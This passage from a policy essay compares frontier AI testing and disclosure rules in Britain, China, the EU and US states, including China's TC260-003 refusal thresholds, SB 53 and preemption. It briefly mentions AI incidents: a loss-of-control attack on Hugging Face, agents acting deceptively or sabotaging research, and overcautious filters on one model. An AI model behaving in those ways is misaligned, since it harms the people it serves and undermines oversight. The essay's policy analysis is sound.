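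His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American securities firms. FINRA is a private organisation that its member firms pay for, so it can hire specialists without relying on the government's budget or pay scales. A similar body for model developers would help with the shortage of expertise that worries people on both sides of the debate. Its common set of tests would let the public compare developers, and it could update those tests faster than Congress could amend a law.

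But the proposal doesn't avoid the question of compulsion, because FINRA isn't voluntary in the way that AISI's tests are. American law generally requires firms that sell securities to the public to join, FINRA can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises it. A testing body without those features would have the same difficulty as AISI when a developer refused. With them, it would be fairly close to an industry-run approval regime under government supervision.

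A body that developers pay for may also set tests that its largest members can easily pass and smaller rivals can't. Public members on its board and published standards would reduce this risk. Foreign open-weight models are a harder problem, since a company such as Moonshot would have little reason to obey an American body.

### The British argument over compulsory testing

At a summit in November 2023, developers agreed to let governments test models before release. But by 2024, MPs were complaining that Britain's new institute, AISI, could not get access to some of them, Rowe reported in *MPs on AI*. Access improved later. Bloomberg now describes AISI as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world.

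After the Hugging Face attack, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the minister for AI on 4 September 2026 to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. She also asked what rules required companies to report such incidents (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

In November, another committee of MPs, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The government has no legal power to get access to models, no way to require evidence of safety before release and no power to stop a dangerous deployment. The committee also found too few controls on companies' internal use of models and too few safeguards for irreversible releases, mainly of open weights.

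The committee praised AISI's work but stressed that AISI is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that AISI will see a new model or hear about an incident, or settle what happens when AISI thinks a model is dangerous and the developer disagrees. The committee wants an international convention and several kinds of law, including a duty on developers to prevent harm. Its argument is partly economic, since it expects people and businesses to adopt AI more slowly if they don't trust the technology.

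AISI added to the pressure with a letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November. Burnham read part of it to MPs the next day. In that passage, quoted in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the institute warned that companies now use AI to build their next models and that this appears to be speeding up development. If so, there may be less time between models, and therefore less time to test them.

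On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, called on AI companies in America and China to let outside experts test their models before launch. Her reason, as reported in *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines* (Constantin, 2026), was that "Released models cannot be recalled". This is true of open-weight models but not of all closed ones, since Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. She also complained that AISI receives only 0.004% of global AI spending. But that share is a poor measure of whether AISI has enough money, since most AI spending goes on things like data centres that a tester doesn't need to build.

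The next day, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a legal duty to test. *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Reynolds feared Britain could lose access to the most advanced models if it acted alone, and thought no single country could pass such a law. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) adds that he noted frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China. Officials also worry that AISI would lose the early access it now gets by agreement if there were a new regulator. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

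Reynolds is right that Britain has limited bargaining power. The September request strengthens his argument, because a British law might require a test that the US government had asked the developer to postpone. The developer could satisfy both governments only by launching later in Britain, and until then British hospitals and banks would face attackers with newer tools than their own. A British law also couldn't stop a Chinese company from publishing a model's parameters on a foreign website.

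But the same request shows that Britain can lose early access without passing any law, since Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI when the institute had no power over the company. Developers that already let AISI test their models would probably not abandon a large market because a law required them to continue. They would have more reason to leave if the law added long delays or gave officials a broad power to block releases, so the danger Reynolds describes depends heavily on the law's terms.

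Parliament could start with a narrower law that lets AISI demand access to any closed model already on sale in Britain, including a version without safeguards, and requires developers to report serious incidents. This would not delay launches, so companies would have little reason to avoid the country. If AISI found a serious fault, the developer could still fix or withdraw a closed model. Testing after release would come too late for open weights, so for those Britain would need agreement from the countries where the developers are based. Reynolds says he wants such agreement before passing a law.

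## Binding rules in China, the European Union and US states

China has required a form of testing since 2023, although Reynolds thought no single country could pass a law requiring tests of frontier models. China also makes developers wait for permission before releasing a model, which neither the European Union nor any American state does. The European Union can now fine developers that fail to evaluate their most powerful models, and three American states have passed disclosure laws.

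| | Main duty before release | Who can stop a release | Main harms targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Pass a security assessment and register | The internet regulator, before or after launch | Banned political and other content, discrimination |
| European Union | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model and reduce serious risks | Nobody routinely in advance, but the Commission can restrict or recall a model | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, large-scale manipulation |
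| California, New York and Illinois | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | Nobody in advance | Catastrophes with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage |

### China's registration system

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public in China must register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The rule applies to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes nearly every public chatbot. Formally the company only files information, but the regulator can refuse the filing, so registration works much like approval.

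The company has to test its model first. A technical standard from February 2024, TC260-003, sets the size of the question banks and the results the model must achieve.

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that could draw out unsafe content | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
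| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

The first question bank covers 31 kinds of risk. Eight of them come under "core socialist values", including subversion, separatism and damage to the country's image, but also terrorism and pornography. The standard recommends at least 50 questions on each kind, so these eight would account for at least 400 questions, a fifth of the smallest permitted bank. Political content probably matters more in practice than this share implies, because officials also question the model themselves.

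The third bank is a good idea that other countries could copy. It includes questions about China's political system and history, so a model can't pass by refusing to discuss them. A similar limit on needless refusals would have exposed the overcautious filters on Claude Fable 5.

The test is much less suited to catastrophic harm. A 90% pass mark allows 100 bad answers in 1,000, which may be tolerable for insults but not for instructions on making a weapon. The standard lists malware and biological weapons only as longer-term dangers that developers should watch for. Published weights, such as those of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, may never go through the test, because the rule covers services offered to the public in China.

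There are no good public figures on how long registration takes. An employee of one Chinese developer told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company had failed at first for unclear reasons and that the process took months. Baidu presented its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the public only at the end of August, two weeks after the rule took effect. Ernie Bot and DeepSeek are on the register, according to China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025).

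The register has grown quickly. Cui (2025) reports that it had 64 services by December 2023 and 302 a year later. By the end of 2025 it had 748, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Another 435 applications had gone through a simpler local registration, which is open to companies that build on a registered model and spares many small firms the full process. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) counted 48 new services in January and February 2026, and Digital Policy Alert counted 72 in March and April, an average of about 30 a month, down from 37 in 2025.

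Registration has not visibly stopped Chinese developers from competing. Raschka estimates that Kimi K3.1 Pro is only about three months behind the best closed models. Limited access to advanced chips probably explains more of that gap than registration does. This is decent evidence that an industry can grow quickly under compulsory review. It is weaker evidence about how much checking whether models can help make weapons would delay releases, because asking a model a few thousand questions about banned content takes far less time than running a laboratory trial.

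China also acts after launch. The regulator can take down unregistered services, and app stores must check that a service has complied before they list it, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). Companion chatbots that imitate people need another security assessment once they reach thresholds such as one million registered users, a later check that suits harms that emerge only through long use.

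### The European Union's rules for powerful models

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Researchers usually estimate that number as

6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. A model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would need about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. That is just above the EU's threshold but far below the 10^26 that the American states use.

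A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the threshold or will cross it, but doesn't need the Commission's permission to launch. The notice may be due long before the model is finished. *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the Washington research centre CSIS compares nine sets of rules, lists four main duties: evaluating the model, assessing and reducing its risks, reporting serious incidents, and keeping the model secure.

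The Act describes these duties only broadly, and a voluntary Code of Practice supplies the details. The European Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed the code. Signatories must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and other serious harm within fifteen.

The code also requires outside evaluation unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the developer can't find suitable experts. Industry objected that the requirement went beyond the Act. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the code, replied that companies shouldn't "grade their own homework".

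These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information or access to a model, require a developer to reduce risks, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains.

The Commission's AI Office soon began to use the milder powers. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the office's first formal questions to 24 August, while *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives 1 September and says that more than 30 companies received them. On 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models"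 in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission does not appear to have fined a developer or recalled a model under these powers.

The Commission prefers to start with technical discussions and use its formal powers only if those fail. This is sensible when both sides are still learning, but it may also reflect a shortage of staff. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), about one for each company that Mills counted. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation to have at least 160 people working on this supervision by 2030.

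Lawfare also describes a November 2025 Commission proposal that would delay the Act's rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The delay would not directly affect enforcement against developers of general-purpose models.

### California's vetoed bill

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which was much stricter than the EU's rules. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and at least $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a safety plan, outside audits and a way to shut a model down completely. Companies that rented out the computing power would have had to check their customers' identities. CSIS reports that even strong European supporters of AI safety would have considered the bill too burdensome at the time.

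SB 1047 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage. Developers would have judged that risk themselves, without needing state approval, but the state could have sued if it disagreed.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening in the debate over the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also said the bill ignored whether anyone used a model in a high-risk setting, an objection close to Howard's argument for regulating uses.

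The first objection is a fair criticism of the threshold but an odd reason to have no law, since a rule that doesn't cover some dangerous models may still cover others. A year later, Newsom signed a narrower law that also used a threshold of 10^26 operations.

### What the three state laws require

That law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also send the state an assessment of the risks from their own use of their models, by default every three months, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). These assessments are useful because the worst incidents of 2026 happened during development.

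California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a report before releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model, but they do not have to wait for anyone to read it. According to JD Supra's *California SB 53*, the report must include basic information such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also include the results of their risk assessment and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

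New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same model, with nearly identical definitions.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting most serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Deadline if lives are in immediate danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
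| Outside audits | Optional | Optional | Annual from 2028 |

California and New York considered requiring outside evaluation but dropped the idea. Illinois kept the requirement in the law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, sees the three laws as a coordinated set, with California contributing disclosure, New York an oversight office, and Illinois the audits. Many developers will probably follow the strictest common standard everywhere, as many companies did with the EU's privacy law.

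Brookings says California's SB 53 requires disclosure rather than limiting what models can do. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

### The first year of SB 53

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, made its first accusation in February, against OpenAI. OpenAI had classed its GPT-5.3-Codex model as a high cybersecurity risk, and its own framework called for safeguards against such a model acting deceptively or sabotaging research. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI said this interpretation was wrong but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026).

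A second dispute is harder to attribute to wording. In May, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in which it promised to assign each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no such tiers in the reports on the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had assessed the models under an older framework, which has no category for loss of control. OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complied with the law.

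No court appears to have decided whether OpenAI broke the law, and the missing tiers may be mainly a paperwork failure. But the law let outsiders see the omission and check it against a specific promise. Its weakness is that developers write these promises themselves, so a company that commits to four detailed assessments, and can break the law by skipping one, takes more legal risk than a company with a vaguer framework. Regulators could reduce this incentive to be vague by setting a minimum list of tests.

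The penalties are also small. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year. The EU could fine a developer that earned $20 billion up to $600 million, or 3% of its revenue. A Senate bill that Mills describes would allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day, or $7.5 million for a violation that lasted 30 days.

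A more serious gap appeared in July. Pho reports that, according to the state, the attack on Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. The law counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. The EU's code might have covered the attack as a serious cybersecurity breach, although OpenAI had not released the model that caused most of the damage. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

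The reporting threshold defeats part of the law's purpose. Ziosi explains in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that SB 53 relies on companies to manage risks and disclose evidence, which government can then verify and use to write better rules. Near misses are some of the most useful evidence because they show what might go wrong before anyone dies. Ziosi wants California to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and to improve its capacity for evaluation.

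### Compliance cost and delay

There seem to be no reliable public figures on what these laws cost frontier developers. The extra cost is probably modest for the largest developers, which already do much of what the laws require, according to CSIS. Publishing a framework costs little if the company has already written one. Outside audits will cost more, but Illinois's audit requirement does not start until 2028.

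Most of the cost of compliance is fixed, so it takes a larger share of revenue at small companies. If compliance requires ten staff who each cost $400,000 a year, the total of $4 million is 0.8% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but 4% for one that earns $100 million. California's legislature responded to this concern. It raised SB 53's revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and removed audits that would have begun in 2030, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

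This exemption spares start-ups most of the work but reduces safety somewhat. A small company with a very dangerous model would still have to publish a basic report, but not the results of a catastrophic risk assessment. A better exemption might depend on the model's abilities as well as the company's revenue, so that a start-up would face the full duties only if its model were dangerous.

SB 53 also does not appear to have delayed any releases. OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 preview in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, all while the law was in force. Delays in Europe are harder to assess because the Commission declined to discuss which versions of the models are available there, according to Cornelißen. A rule that only requires developers to publish their own assessments should seldom delay a launch for long, but compulsory outside tests might.

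### Rules tied to computing power

Developers can easily measure computing power before a model exists, so they can tell early whether a law will apply. But computing power is a rough guide to danger. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) summarises the criticism that SB 1047's fixed threshold could have covered routine models as computing became cheaper, while missing smaller models that became dangerous through more efficient training. Hackenburg and colleagues' small model is an example of the second problem, since they made it much more persuasive without making it larger.

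The EU's rule deals better than California's with models that the threshold misclassifies. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and a developer above it can argue that its model poses none. California's legislators removed a power that would have let the attorney general adjust the definitions, so officials can now only recommend changes to the legislature. Leaving changes to the legislature gives elected politicians more control, but each change may take a year or more.

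Regulators could instead use a threshold only to decide which models need a quick test of their abilities. Models that did badly at hacking and weapons tasks could then be exempt from the heavier duties. This would reduce the burden on harmless large models, but it would still miss dangerous small ones unless regulators could test those too.

### Free speech and licensing

A law requiring permission to release a model would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The closest precedent is *Bernstein v. US Department of State*, a 1990s case about a researcher who wanted to publish an encryption program. The government treated the program as a weapon that needed an export licence, but a district court agreed with the researcher that the code was speech. On appeal, the judges distinguished source code, which people read, from object code, which instructs a machine.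 The case never reached the Supreme Court and did not settle the question.

Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model, and text that people create with it, but not the weights. Weights resemble object code because nobody reads their billions of numbers to learn what the developer thinks. Even if a court did protect the weights, they expect approval rules to survive as an "administrative prior restraint", a licensing system with procedural safeguards. They think Congress would have to pass a new law to authorise such a system.

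The US Supreme Court set out safeguards for film censorship in a 1965 case. A censor had to decide quickly and go to court to justify a ban, and the court had to give a prompt final ruling. By analogy, an AI regulator that could leave an application unanswered for a year would be in a weak legal position. A short deadline and a quick appeal would strengthen it.

Secrecy rules for AI research would be much harder to defend. Mark and Scher expect courts to demand proof of a direct, immediate and irreparable threat before the government could stop researchers from publishing.

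Disclosure laws can raise free speech problems too, because they force companies to speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech. SB 53 should be easier to defend where it requires companies to report facts, such as who tested a model and what they found. A requirement to state an opinion on a disputed risk might be harder to defend in court.

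### Whether Washington can override the states

Opponents of state laws argue that 50 different sets of rules would burden developers and slow the country down. States introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, by Dunne's count. The complaint is fairly weak for frontier models so far, because the three laws are so similar. OpenAI supports them as the basis of a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

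Congress can override state AI laws but has not done so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to sue states and threatened to withhold federal money from those with "onerous" AI laws. Dunne thinks this pressure led Colorado, Utah and Texas to repeal or narrow some measures, but it did not stop the frontier laws.

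EPIC, a privacy group that has contested each federal attempt since then to override state AI laws, argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase them (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). That is broadly right about executive orders, which are not statutes, but courts can suspend a state law. Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems has been on hold since April 2026, when a judge barred enforcement until the court rules on a request from the developer xAI, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

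A federal law could settle the matter. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act and asked for comments before introducing it (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The draft would require disclosure and incident reports from frontier developers and restrict state regulation for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Dunne reads it as also requiring a federally licensed outside body to assess a model before it reaches the market, which would be stricter than any of the three state laws.

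On that reading, developers would get one set of rules and the public would get a stronger check, which seems a reasonable exchange. But Congress might keep the restriction on states and weaken the check during negotiations. California might then be unable to fix a reporting rule that missed the attack on Hugging Face for three years, which is a long time for this technology.
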